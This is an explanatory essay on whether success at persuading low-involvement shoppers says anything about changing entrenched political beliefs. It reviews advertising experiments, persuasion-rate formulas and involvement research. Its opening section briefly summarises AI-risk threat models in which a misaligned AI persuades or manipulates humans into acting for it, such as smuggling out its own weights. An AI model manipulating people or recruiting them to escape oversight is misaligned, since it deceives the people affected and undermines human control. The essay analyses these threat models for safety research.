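# Why changing a low-involvement purchase decision differs from changing entrenched political beliefs

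## The two kinds of change and the inference that links them

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people think or do through messages rather than payment or force. Researchers have measured it for about a century, mostly among shoppers, voters, donors and investors, and in the past few years many have turned to studying AI systems that persuade in conversation. The people being persuaded can be in very different positions. A shopper who usually buys one brand of disposable razor (a product psychologists chose for a classic advertising experiment) might see an advertisement for another brand and buy that one on the next trip to the store. A committed supporter of a political party might hear an argument for leaving it after voting for it for twenty years alongside most friends and relatives. Advertisers persuade shoppers often enough to make a living from it. How much can we infer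 from their success about the chances of persuading the party supporter?

### What changes in each case

"Changing someone's mind" can mean several things. Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2005), in *Attitudes*, treat a belief as a judgement of how likely something is to have an attribute, such as how likely Coca-Cola is to be sweet. An attitude is a person's overall favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a brand, a policy or a party. Outsiders can check at least some beliefs against the facts, such as a belief about the temperature at which water freezes. Few attitudes would pass such a check, because people's tastes in politics and products vary so much. An attitude may stay in memory for years, but people also form attitudes on the spot from whatever information is in front of them.

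To choose is to select one of the available options, and to act is to do something that others could observe, such as buying, voting or signing. People sometimes choose but never act, for example when they decide to give to charity and then forget.

Loyalty is a lasting commitment that survives particular disappointments. Repeat purchases alone don't establish it, since they can also result from habit or convenience. Oliver (1999), in *Whence Consumer Loyalty?*, reserves the word for buyers who are deeply committed to a brand and return to it "despite situational influences and marketing efforts" that might have made them switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* describes a disposition to stick with an association even when doing so might be to the loyal person's disadvantage. The association is usually one that the person has come to think of as "mine or ours". Philosophers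 disagree about whether someone can be loyal to a brand in that sense. Some limit loyalty to people and groups, while others extend it to almost anything a person can become attached to.

The shopper, then, changed a choice and an action. The shopper may also have come to believe that the new razor shaves closer, and perhaps formed a mild attitude at the shelf, but didn't have to give up a loyalty. Abandoning a party means giving up a loyalty, and usually forming a new attitude to both parties and new beliefs about what they do in office. A persuader who wanted only an action would need to change much less, since a partisan might stay home on election day, or vote once for the other party to avoid a bad candidate, and remain a partisan.

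Some voters do change parties. Pew Research Center (2020) interviewed the same 11,077 registered American voters five times between September 2018 and July 2020. By the end, 9% of those who began as Republicans or leaned Republican had moved to the Democrats, and 9% of those who began as Democrats or leaned Democratic had moved the other way. These figures include people who only leaned towards a party, so the rate among committed supporters was presumably lower. The figures also don't show how many people switched because of persuasion.

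### The inference in four premises

Writers on AI often pass from the first kind of change to the second. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran experiments in which chatbots steered people towards sponsored e-books, and warned that the same capability could in principle serve political microtargeting. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion to arrive well before superhuman general intelligence, a remark that Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes as a sign of how high in the industry the worry reaches. Written out in full, the reasoning needs four premises:

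1. Optimised messages, meaning messages that someone has refined by testing or tailored to the recipient, reliably change what people buy. The evidence is in *What advertising and AI sales conversations change in cheap purchases*.
2. They do so through general powers over human judgement. This depends on how much thought buyers give to a message (*Involvement and how closely people examine a message*) and on whether the methods travel (*Which selling techniques carry over to beliefs and loyalties*).
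3. Those powers also work on strongly held beliefs and loyalties. Three sections bear on this: *Attitude strength in shoppers and in voters*, *Identity, motivated reasoning and the response to evidence*, and *How far political opinions move, and for how long*.
4. Changing such beliefs and loyalties is what a dangerous AI would need to do. The relevant sections are *The difference between changing an opinion and getting an action* and *What a misaligned AI would need people to do*.

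The conclusion is that an AI which sells well already has, or nearly has, the ability that would make a persuasive AI dangerous.

The inference from sales to a general power of persuasion is easy to miss. A large effect on purchases might come from the persuader's skill or the buyer's indifference, and sales figures alone are not enough to separate the two. There may also be no single power of persuasion to generalise. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes persuasion broadly construed as "a loose family of abilities", including argument, relationship-building, hijacking attention, and outright deception. If that is right, skill at recommending e-books is weak evidence of skill at founding a new ideology.

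The premise about what a dangerous AI needs is different, because the risk is greater if it is false. Even if AI systems cannot change deep loyalties, that is reassuring only if a dangerous AI would have to change them. In Tadepalli's scenario, an AI that cannot yet act in the world by itself convinces humans to act for it, and a person can do someone a favour without changing their core beliefs. The talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* treats influence over a person as a step towards other risks, including the smuggling out of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further and rejects the comparison of a dangerous AI to a salesman. It argues that people will have excellent reasons to trust an AI's advice, and that the hard part will be noticing which piece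 of it is wrong.

### Six differences inside one comparison

The razor and party cases differ in at least six respects, but these differences need not occur together. Two other cases show that they can occur separately. One is a motorcyclist who has ridden a single make for thirty years and, in Oliver's phrase, "will have no other". The other is a voter who reaches the bottom of a long ballot and finds a measure on water district bonds.

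| | Disposable razor | Leaving a party | Lifelong brand loyalist | Obscure ballot measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal cost of error | A few dollars and a poor shave | Tiny for a single vote; possibly large among friends | The price of a motorcycle | Close to nothing |
| Prior commitment | Habit at most | Decades | Decades | None |
| Group membership | None | Strong | Often an owners' club | None, unless a party takes a side |
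| Acceptable substitutes | Many | Few, and the main one is the rival | None, in the rider's eyes | Either answer will do |
| Reversibility | At the next purchase | At the next election for the vote; slower for the friendships | By selling at a loss | Only by another public decision |
| Opponents who argue back | Other brands, faintly | Rival campaigns and fellow partisans | Other brands, which the rider ignores | Often nobody |

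The motorcyclist resembles the partisan in most rows of the table, and the puzzled voter resembles the razor buyer, even though each pair consists of one person making a purchase and one forming a political view.

The cost-of-error row fits the usual contrast least. One ballot almost never decides an election, so a voter who is wrong about economic policy loses almost nothing materially by the mistake. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, cite the economist Anthony Downs's related point that voters have too little incentive to seek out political information. The partisan's material stakes are closer to a razor buyer's than to those of a patient choosing a surgeon, and the losses a partisan risks by switching are mostly social.

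Prior commitment can also make people harder to persuade, in shopping as well as in politics. In a study of a new yogurt that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review, one extra television advertisement a week had as much effect as a ten-cent price cut among households that had never bought the product. Among households that had bought it, the effect was a fifth of that size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also cite a finding that politically aware Americans revised their view of Ronald Reagan less than others did after the Iran-Contra scandal, in part because they already knew more about his record.

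The usual contrast holds up better for substitutes, at least in the United States. Many buyers of breakfast cereal, Oliver's example, treat two or more brands as interchangeable. Two parties dominate American politics, and YouGov finds that nearly eight in ten voters identify with or lean towards one of them. Partisans vote almost uniformly for their own side's candidates, according to Good Authority's *Long-standing Democratic advantage in party identification is gone*. A cereal buyer can therefore switch between similar brands, while a partisan's nearest alternative is the opposing party.

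Persuaders face opposition in commerce too, where competitors aim messages and discounts at the customers who seem most loyal to another seller. But the e-book shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' study dealt with one chatbot and no rival, and experiments on political opinion also commonly use a single persuader.

An experimenter who compared razors with party loyalty would therefore vary six things at once and could not tell which one caused the difference. For the same reason, a large effect on opinions about a policy participants had barely heard of is weak evidence about entrenched beliefs, even though the policy is political.

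### How researchers measure an effect

Studies of persuasion report their results in three main units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another.

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If 30% of one group buy a product and 20% of another group do, the effect is ten points. Researchers also use the term for a one-point move on a scale from 0 to 100. A five-point shift in average agreement on that scale could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way, possibly without anyone changing sides.

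A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare questions that used different scales. In a bell-shaped distribution, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would move a person from the middle to about the 56th percentile. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which conversations with an AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations. No fixed formula converts one of these figures into the other.

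The persuasion rate takes account of who received the message and who still had room to change. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

f = [(yT − yC) / (eT − eC)] × [1 / (1 − y0)]

- yT is the share of the treatment group, the people to whom the persuader directs the message, who take the desired action.
- yC is the share of the control group who take it.
- eT and eC are the shares of those two groups who actually receive the message.
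- y0 is the share who would take the action if there were no message at all.

Suppose a razor company sends a video advertisement to 1,000 shoppers and does not send it to another 1,000. In the first group 60% watch it, and in the second 10% see it elsewhere. Afterwards 32% of the first group and 22% of the second (yC) buy the razor, and the company knows that 20% (y0) would have bought it without any advertisement. Dividing the 0.10 difference in purchases by the 0.50 difference in exposure gives 0.20. Dividing that by 0.80, which is 1 minus y0, gives 0.25, so the advertisement persuaded a quarter of the viewers who would not otherwise have bought the razor. When y0 is unknown, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use yC instead, which here would give 25.6%.

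The last factor can reverse a ranking. In one experiment in the survey, a clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12. The share who bought something rose by 2.8 points among infrequent customers and 2.3 among frequent ones, but the persuasion rate was 4.3% for the infrequent and 7.0% for the frequent, because fewer of the frequent customers remained to persuade. Exposure matters just as much. The arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote share by about 0.4 points, but so few extra people watched it that the formula, adapted for vote shares, gives a persuasion rate of 11.6%. These figures don't establish that votes are easier to move than clothing sales, because the catalogue rates are lower bounds. The survey had no data on how many people read the catalogues, so the calculation counts everyone as a reader.

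Studies can also use the same label for different measures. Salvi and colleagues use "Persuasion Rate" for the share of people who picked a sponsored book, which was 61.2% with a persuasive chatbot and 22.4% with an ordinary search page. Applying the formula to those numbers, with the search page as the control, gives 50%.

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) raises a deeper difficulty with the formula. It is meant to measure the share of people who would act with the message, among those who would not act without it. The formula gives exactly that share when everyone in the treatment group and no one in the control group receives the message, and the message deters no one from acting. Otherwise, its first factor describes only the people who saw the message because the persuader sent it to them, while its second describes everyone. The result may not apply to any real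 group, and the usual approximation can exceed 100%. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) uses the formula to calculate a rate of 17.28% in an Italian case about voting against Silvio Berlusconi's coalition, and concludes that this is not a valid persuasion rate for any meaningful part of the population.

If the invented razor company did not know y0, Jun and Lee's method would place the rate among all shoppers somewhere between 13% and 68%. The range is so wide because the trial does not show how the 40% who never pressed play would have responded. That gap may not matter much for razors, but it matters in politics because the people who decline to hear out the other party are likely to include its firmest opponents.

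Jun and Lee also offer a version of the persuasion rate for choices with three outcomes, which is better suited to studying partisans. It counts only people who would otherwise have voted for somebody else, whereas the ordinary rate also includes those who would have stayed at home. A turnout drive can therefore achieve a high ordinary rate without converting any opponents. For example, a 1998 door-to-door canvass in New Haven that only asked people to vote had a persuasion rate of 15.6%.

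## Involvement and how closely people examine a message

If razor advertisements work mainly because buyers are indifferent, their success is a poor guide to politics, since people presumably think harder about what matters to them. Psychologists use the term "involvement" for how much a person feels that a matter bears on their own life, values or standing. A low-involvement purchase is cheap, often habitual and made with little thought, and a wrong choice does little harm. Experiments suggest that whether involvement makes people harder to persuade depends on why they care.

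### The elaboration likelihood model

By the late 1970s, psychologists had many theories of persuasion and many conflicting results. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tried to reconcile them with the elaboration likelihood model, now one of the most cited theories in advertising research. Elaboration is how much a person thinks about the merits of what a message says.

In the elaboration likelihood model, people examine a message closely only if they are both motivated and able to. Motivation comes mainly from personal relevance, but also from being responsible for the decision and from need for cognition, the trait of habitually enjoying demanding thought. Ability depends on time, background knowledge, clear wording and freedom from distraction. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* gives the example of a juror who badly wants to reach the right verdict but can't follow an expert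 witness's jargon, and so judges the witness by credentials or confidence.

A person who is both motivated and able to examine a message thinks through its arguments and forms their own responses to them. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route to persuasion. Good arguments mostly prompt favourable thoughts, which move the person's attitude towards the message. Poor arguments prompt objections, so a careful reader may end up liking the product less than a careless one does.

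Someone who lacks either motivation or ability takes the peripheral route and relies on cues that need little thought, such as a likeable speaker or an expert's endorsement. The number of arguments can also be a cue, whatever their quality, which may matter when AI systems fill a conversation with factual claims (*How far political opinions move, and for how long*). The routes are the two ends of a continuum. Petty and Cacioppo expect moderately involved people to use what they know about the source to decide how much thought the message deserves.

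Experiments on distraction provide some of the better evidence that people are persuaded by their own thoughts about a message. Distracting the audience usually makes a strong message less persuasive. But as Simply Psychology explains, moderate distraction can make a weak message more persuasive, because it keeps listeners from thinking of objections.

People can examine a message closely and still judge it unfairly. Lien (2001), in *Elaboration Likelihood Model in Consumer Research*, distinguishes objective processing, in which people judge a message on its merits, from biased processing, in which a strong prior opinion leads them to think of support for messages they agree with and objections to those they don't. Lien's examples of biased processing are brand-loyal and highly dissatisfied customers, but political partisans would fit just as well.

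Petty and Cacioppo predict that attitudes people form through thought will last longer, resist later attack better and predict behaviour better than attitudes they form from cues. Chaiken's (1980) *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* offers some support for the claim about duration. Participants read either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker. Those who expected a later discussion of the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likeability made no difference. Opinion changes based on the content also lasted longer.

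If the prediction is right, persuading people with a celebrity endorsement achieves less than persuading them with an argument, even if both groups give the same answers on a questionnaire soon afterward.

### The razor experiment

The best-known test of the model in advertising is an experiment with disposable razors. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, gave 160 undergraduates at the University of Missouri a booklet of twelve magazine advertisements, ten of them real. The sixth was for Edge, a fictitious disposable razor. The experimenters varied three things, with two versions of each (a 2 × 2 × 2 design), and randomly assigned 20 students to each of the eight combinations.

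- **Involvement.** Every student was due a free gift. Half expected to choose a brand of disposable razor, and read that Edge would soon be on trial sale in their own city. The other half expected to choose a toothpaste, and read that the Edge trial would take place only on the East Coast.
- **Argument quality.** In the strong version, Edge had a coating that eliminated nicks and had given twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. In the weak version, it floated in water, came in various colours and gave no more nicks than the competition.
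- **Endorser.** The advertisement showed either two well-liked sports stars, one from golf and one from tennis, or two ordinary-looking residents of Bakersfield, California.

In an earlier study of shampoo, attractive endorsers had helped as much under high involvement as under low. Petty and Cacioppo concluded afterwards that the endorsers' hair had probably served as evidence that the shampoo worked. Before the razor study, the researchers therefore checked that most people considered an endorser's fame irrelevant to a razor's quality.

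After finishing the booklet, students rated Edge on three scales from −4 to 4. The average ratings were as follows.

| | Weak arguments | Strong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Low involvement, ordinary citizens | −0.12 | 0.96 |
| Low involvement, sports stars | 1.21 | 1.85 |
| High involvement, ordinary citizens | −1.10 | 1.98 |
| High involvement, sports stars | −1.36 | 1.80 |

Among students who expected toothpaste (the low-involvement group), the sports stars raised the rating by about 1.1 points and strong arguments raised it by about 0.9. Among those who expected a razor, the difference between strong and weak arguments grew to about 3.1 points, while the sports stars made no reliable difference. The arguments had a statistically significant effect on the low-involvement students, only a little smaller than that of the sports stars, so Simply Psychology overstates the result when it says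 these students largely ignored the arguments.

Involvement made students much harder to persuade with weak arguments and, if anything, slightly easier to persuade with strong ones. Involved students rated the Edge razor about 1.8 points lower than the others did when the arguments were weak, and about half a point higher when the arguments were strong. Because the drop was larger than the rise, their average rating was lower overall, at 0.31 compared with 0.99. That lower average is not evidence that involvement makes people resistant to persuasion in general.

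The students also rated how likely they were to buy Edge the next time they needed a razor. Strong arguments raised the average rating from 1.68 to 2.23 on a four-point scale, with a larger effect under high involvement. The sports stars did not raise it. Attitudes and intentions correlated at 0.59 among involved students and 0.36 among the rest, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Petty and colleagues took this as support for the prediction that attitudes formed through careful thought are better guides to behaviour. They also took it as evidence against the advertising researcher Herbert Krugman's view, quoted in Greenwald and Leavitt (1984), that under low involvement a change in attitude can follow a purchase instead of preceding it. But the experiment measured only whether students intended to buy the razor, not whether they bought it.

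The study also gave little direct evidence about thinking. Students asked to list the thoughts they had had about the advertisement listed about one on average, and neither involvement nor anything else in the design affected their answers. Petty and colleagues attribute this to the delay, since students listed their thoughts only after seeing all twelve advertisements. That is plausible, but it means the researchers had to infer the amount of thought from the pattern of ratings, the same pattern that thought was supposed to explain.

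The involved students saw the same cheap razor as everyone else, but a free gift was enough to make them examine it. A razor is therefore not always a low-involvement product. An experimenter can make people care about one for half an hour, and someone who has just cut themselves shaving may already care.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Three decades later, Kerr, Schultz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 218 people in Australia, 315 in Britain and 140 in the United States (*Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*, 2015). They tested nine of the original findings in each country, and three of the 27 tests reproduced the original result. The correlation between attitudes and intentions was not clearly higher under high involvement in any of the countries, and in Australia and the United States it was higher under low involvement.

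The replications often failed to create the conditions they were meant to compare, so they are weaker evidence against the model than they first appear. In the original, 93% of the high-involvement students correctly remembered that they would be choosing a razor, compared with 75% in the American replication, 70% in the British and 50% in the Australian. Recognition of the celebrities fell from 94% to 74% in Britain and 36% in the other two countries. Kerr and colleagues also replaced the old arguments with claims from modern razor makers' websites, and participants in Australia and the United States did not find the strong set more persuasive than the weak one. Without that difference, the experiments in those two countries could not show whether involved people respond more to good arguments.

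The British sample provides the better test because the manipulations worked best there. All three successful reproductions came from it, including the finding that argument strength affected purchase intentions more when involvement was high. Attitudes leaned the other way, with argument strength having a clear effect under low involvement and no detectable effect under high involvement, although the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). British participants also preferred the razor when ordinary citizens endorsed it, but they liked the celebrities no more than the citizens, which weakens this result as evidence against the original findings.

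Kerr and colleagues suggest that consumers think differently in a faster, digital world. A simpler possibility is that their manipulations were weaker. They doubt that this is a sufficient explanation, but they cannot distinguish between the two with their data. They also mention a close replication from 1990, which used slightly different products and found little or no support for the model well before most people shopped online.

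Research on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking, has had a similar history. Petty and Cacioppo reported in the 1980s that people high in this trait distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. In 2016, Many Labs 3, a project in which about twenty research sites repeated well-known psychology experiments, did not find this effect. Luttrell, Petty and Xu responded in 2017 by running the project's version alongside one they considered a better test, and found the effect only with their own. When the Many Labs researchers tried that version at nine sites, the effect appeared again but was much smaller.

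Explaining failures this way risks making the theory impossible to disprove. Petty and Cacioppo define strong arguments as those that prompt mostly favourable thoughts when people think about them. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) quotes an objection from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe that this definition allows only one result. If stronger arguments failed to persuade careful readers more, researchers would conclude that the manipulation was defective. The shampoo study shows a similar problem with cues. If an endorser unexpectedly influences careful readers, researchers can reclassify the endorser as an argument after the fact.

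Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) question whether there are two routes to persuasion. They point out that arguments in the early experiments tended to be long and complicated, while cues were short and simple, so people with little motivation may just have used whatever was easiest to understand. If the cue is an expert's résumé several pages long, only people who are thinking hard will be influenced by it. On this account, persuasion is a single process of reasoning from evidence, and motivation determines how much difficult evidence a person gets through.

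For comparing shoppers with partisans, the number of routes matters less than whether people pay more attention to merits, and less to easy cues, when they care about getting something right. There is reasonable evidence that they do. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found this pattern with a proposed university exam, and Verplanken (1991), in *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, found part of it in a field experiment. Adults of various ages read about the risks of using coal to generate electricity, and credible sources had an advantage only among people who were unlikely to think much about the message. Simply Psychology reports that Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. The razor figures probably overstate the size of the effect.

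### Caring about outcomes, values and impressions

An older theory, social judgement theory, made a much more pessimistic prediction about involved audiences. The psychologists Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif developed it in the 1950s and 1960s. In this theory, people compare a message with their existing position. The views they find tolerable lie around that position and form the latitude of acceptance. The views they find objectionable lie further away and form the latitude of rejection. There may be a latitude of non-commitment between the two.

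Suppose two voters both think the top rate of income tax should be 40%. One is mildly interested and might accept anything from 35% to 45%, reject anything below 25% or above 60%, and have no firm view about the rest. The other cares deeply and might accept only 38% to 42% and reject everything else. The first voter would then consider a proposal for 50%, while the second would oppose it. The Sherifs added that people tend to see nearby positions as closer to their own than they are, and distant ones as further away. People also tend to regard a message far from their own position as propaganda. In this theory, involvement widens the latitude of rejection, so highly involved people should be harder to persuade.

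Petty and colleagues thought their results with Edge razors showed this to be only partly correct at best, since involvement had increased the effect of good arguments. But unlike the tax voters, the students in their study had no existing position to defend.

Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, argued that researchers had been using "involvement" to mean different things. They defined it as a motivational state that arises when an attitude becomes linked to part of a person's self-concept, and they grouped the research by which part that was.

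Outcome-relevant involvement arises when a topic is linked to something the person hopes to obtain soon. Experimenters usually created it by telling students that a new exam might begin at their own university next year, rather than at a distant university or in ten years. The razor study also examined this type of involvement. Value-relevant involvement arises when a topic is linked to the person's enduring values. Researchers usually identified it by asking people how important an issue was to them or how many positions on it they rejected. Impression-relevant involvement is concern about how one's opinion will look to others, which experimenters created by telling participants that they would have to discuss or defend their views.

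Johnson and Eagly then combined 38 studies. The figures below are differences in persuasion between highly involved and less involved people, in standard deviations. A negative figure means the highly involved were less persuaded.

| Source of involvement | Studies | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Values | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
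| Impressions | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

People who cared about outcomes were more persuaded by strong arguments and less persuaded by weak ones, roughly as Petty and Cacioppo had predicted, and the two effects cancelled out in the average. People whose values were involved were less persuaded by both, as the Sherifs had predicted, though the difference was about half as large when the arguments were strong. People who expected to defend their views in public were slightly less persuaded whatever the quality of the arguments, though this result comes from only five studies. Johnson and Eagly suggest that they were being cautious, because a moderate position is the easiest to defend when you do not know what your audience thinks.

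These figures compare how much attitudes changed in different groups, so they do not show that highly involved people failed to change theirs. The figures come from questionnaires that participants filled in soon after the message, so they provide no evidence about whether the changes lasted.

The results for outcomes also differ between research groups. Studies by Petty, Cacioppo and others with links to Ohio State University found large effects of involvement, at 0.56 for strong arguments and −0.58 for weak ones. Other researchers found effects of 0.14 and 0.01. Johnson and Eagly could not explain the gap. Independent raters judged the strong arguments to be similarly strong in both sets of studies, and the weak ones similarly weak. The Ohio State researchers may have been better at making people feel involved, or less inclined to publish disappointing results, but too few studies had measured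 involvement directly for Johnson and Eagly to check the first explanation. If the other researchers' results are more accurate, caring about an outcome makes people only slightly more responsive to good arguments.

### Whether values are a special case

Petty and Cacioppo did not accept the division. They had already suggested that the older studies found resistance because their messages used weak arguments, which involved people would object to. In response, Johnson and Eagly asked 182 undergraduates to rate the arguments from the original studies on a 15-point scale. Arguments from the studies of values averaged 8.5 and those from the studies of outcomes averaged 8.1, so weak arguments do not explain the difference well.

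Another part of the disagreement is harder to settle. In a 1990 reply, Petty and Cacioppo maintained that personal relevance encourages thought whether it comes from outcomes or values, and that other differences between the studies could account for the resistance. The studies did differ in many other ways. Those on values mostly concerned social issues that people already knew a lot about, such as abortion or the Vietnam War. Those on outcomes mostly concerned university policies that students had hardly considered, and 11 of the 20 used the same proposal for a comprehensive exam. Someone may resist an argument about abortion because of their values, or because they have heard it before and know how to answer it.

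Later work supports Petty and Cacioppo on how much people think about a message. Blankenship and Wegener (2008), in *Opening the Mind to Close It*, had people consider a message in light of values that were either important or unimportant to them. People who considered important values examined the message more closely and formed attitudes that were more resistant to a later attack. An earlier version of the research, *Opening the mind before it closes*, reports that people examined the message more closely even when they did not see the resulting attitude as expressing their core values.

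That result doesn't show that involved people are open-minded, because a person can think carefully while forming an attitude and then use that thinking to defend it. Lien's distinction between objective and biased processing allows for this, and Petty and Cacioppo accepted that their usual predictions might fail when an issue was closely tied to someone's central values. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether a committed person will resist than about why. The reason matters to a persuader because better evidence might overcome resistance that comes from knowledge and counterarguments, but if the resistance comes from the value itself, the persuader may need to show that the proposal serves that value.

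Johnson and Eagly also suspect that the effects of outcome involvement may occur mainly when people are forming attitudes, not when they are changing them. If so, it would be harder to apply the razor study to politics. A Purdue dissertation that Eagly supervised, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, tested a similar idea in two experiments. Involvement made people respond more to the difference between strong and weak arguments, but only when they knew little about the topic. The dissertation concludes that this form of involvement may not affect more firmly established attitudes.

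### A car and a moral conviction

A person buying a family car and a person who believes that capital punishment is always wrong are both highly involved, but they want different things from an argument. The buyer is about to spend a lot of money and wants to avoid a mistake. Good crash-test results help with that, so a salesperson who has them has reason to want the buyer to read them carefully. Unless the buyer is already attached to a make, they have no position to protect and will welcome learning that another car is safer.

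The opponent of capital punishment may read an argument just as slowly. But this person holds the belief for reasons other than deterrence, so even good evidence that executions deter murder would not address those reasons, and accepting the argument's conclusion would mean giving up something they regard as part of who they are. Johnson and Eagly's figures suggest that a strong argument would still persuade this person more than a weak one, but that either would be more persuasive to someone who cared less.

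Political beliefs are often tied to strong values but have little direct effect on the believer's own life. Because a single ballot makes so little difference, a voter has much less reason than a car buyer to get the answer right, but may have deep moral commitments and friends who expect a particular answer. When a political decision would affect someone directly, such as a local measure that would raise a homeowner's water bill, that person may read the details much as a car buyer would.

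Purchases can also involve values. Some people buy an electric car because they consider it a moral duty, and a motorcyclist who has ridden one make for thirty years is unlikely to read a rival's brochure neutrally. Calling either a "high-involvement purchase" would hide how these buyers differ from someone who just wants a reliable car. A persuader with good arguments is likely to gain from making the ordinary car buyer care more about the decision, but has much less to gain from doing the same with the motorcyclist or an opponent of capital punishment.

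## What advertising and AI sales conversations change in cheap purchases

The students who rated the Edge razor never had to buy one, so we can't tell from their answers whether optimised messages reliably change what people buy. The inference from selling to political persuasion starts from the premise that such messages do. Testing that premise requires data on real sales, or at least on choices with something at stake. Even a change in sales wouldn't show that opinions had changed, because people can start buying a different razor without thinking it is any better.

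### Buying without being convinced

A shopper may have bought the same disposable razors for years and still struggle to explain what is good about them. The shopper might switch because the store has run out of that brand or moved a rival to eye level. An advertisement might make the rival's name familiar, so that the shopper notices a packet that was always on the shelf. In an online store, the shopper might switch after looking first at whatever is at the top of the list. None of these changes requires the shopper to believe that the new razor shaves closer. As long as both razors seem good enough, a small influence can change which one the shopper buys.

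Habit makes cheap purchases look more settled than they are. Buying the same product every month saves shoppers the trouble of comparing, and they can keep doing it for years because nothing interrupts them. When something does, they may start buying a different product just as habitually, with no more conviction than before.

In the traditional account of advertising, an advertisement makes people want a product, and they buy it as a result. Salespeople have taught this for about a century as "attention, interest, desire, action". Marketing researchers call it the strong theory of advertising because it describes advertisements as converting people.

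Krugman (1965), in *The Impact of Television Advertising*, argued that television advertising can produce sales without first changing attitudes, especially when buyers are not very involved. Advertisements may instead change which of a person's existing attitudes is most prominent, and so how the person sees the product. For example, someone might think that one toothpaste tastes better and another whitens better. After months of advertisements about white teeth, they think of whiteness in the store and buy the whitening brand, even though their opinion of how each toothpaste tastes and whitens hasn't changed. They decide whether they like the new toothpaste after buying and using it.

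Andrew Ehrenberg, a British statistician who spent decades studying household purchase records, proposed what became known as the weak theory of advertising. He found that most people who buy a brand also buy its competitors, moving among a few brands they consider acceptable. An advertisement may remind them that a brand exists and occasionally lead someone to try it, but their experience of the product decides whether they buy it again. On this view, advertising for an established brand mainly reinforces existing customers' habit of buying it.

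The two ideas are compatible. Krugman's idea explains how an advertisement could lead someone to buy a product without convincing them, and Ehrenberg's explains why a company might keep paying for advertisements that hardly raise its sales. Sales figures don't directly measure what buyers think, but if advertising regularly converted people, companies that advertised more should sell noticeably more.

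### Television and online advertising

The effect of advertising on sales is hard to measure because companies advertise where and when they already expect to sell more. Ice cream makers, for example, presumably advertise in summer, when they would sell more anyway.

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) addressed this problem in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* for 288 brands of packaged consumer goods in the United States. They compared weekly sales within the same stores, adjusting for the season and national trends. They argue that most of the remaining differences in advertising come from how television stations sell their slots. Companies buy as much as 80% of the slots well in advance and often get leftover ones in bundles, so a city may see more soup advertisements in a given week for reasons unrelated to local demand for soup. As a check, they also compared stores on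 either side of the borders between television markets and got nearly identical results.

The effects are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% increase in advertising. The median was 0.014, counting purchases over the following year as well as immediate ones. At that rate, a company that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more. The estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 66% of the brands, clearly positive for 26%, and clearly negative for 7%.

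When data are noisy, a real effect can produce an estimate that is indistinguishable from zero. Shapiro and colleagues therefore looked separately at brands for which they had a fair chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.05. The share of estimates indistinguishable from zero stayed at about 65%, and the estimates clustered more tightly around zero. Most of the effects therefore seem to be small rather than just hard to detect.

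Earlier reviews of published studies reported average elasticities above 0.15, roughly ten times the new median. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that some of those studies adjusted too little for where companies choose to advertise, and that journals preferred striking results. In their own data, leaving out the adjustments doubled the median.

Such small effects rarely cover the cost of the advertising. If manufacturers keep 30% of the retail price as their margin, the typical brand lost most of what it spent on a week's advertising. Only about a third of brands appeared to gain from their advertising overall compared with not advertising at all, and for most brands the estimate was too uncertain to show whether they gained or lost.

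This is roughly what the weak theory predicts for large national brands, which nearly every shopper has heard of and many have tried. But the result would look the same if much of the advertising did nothing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what happens when a famous brand stops advertising for many years, and they can't learn that from a model that follows each advertisement for only one year. By contrast, the yogurt study that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review looked at a new product, and the advertisements worked on households that had never bought it. This suggests that advertising does more when people still have something to learn about a product.

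Online platforms can run experiments by withholding an advertisement from randomly chosen users. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 such experiments on Facebook, in which the control group instead saw the runner-up in the auction for the slot. Lift is the percentage by which an advertisement raises an outcome among the people who see it. The median lift was 29% for early steps such as viewing a product page, 18% for intermediate steps such as adding something to a cart, and 5% for final steps such as buying or registering. About 40% of the results for final steps were indistinguishable from zero.

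A 5% lift is a small absolute effect here because few people would have bought anything without the advertisement. The median effect on final steps was 0.0002, or two extra people for every 10,000 who saw the advertisement. That makes the persuasion rate about 0.02%. The sample leaves out small advertisers and those that don't run experiments, so it may not represent online advertising in general.

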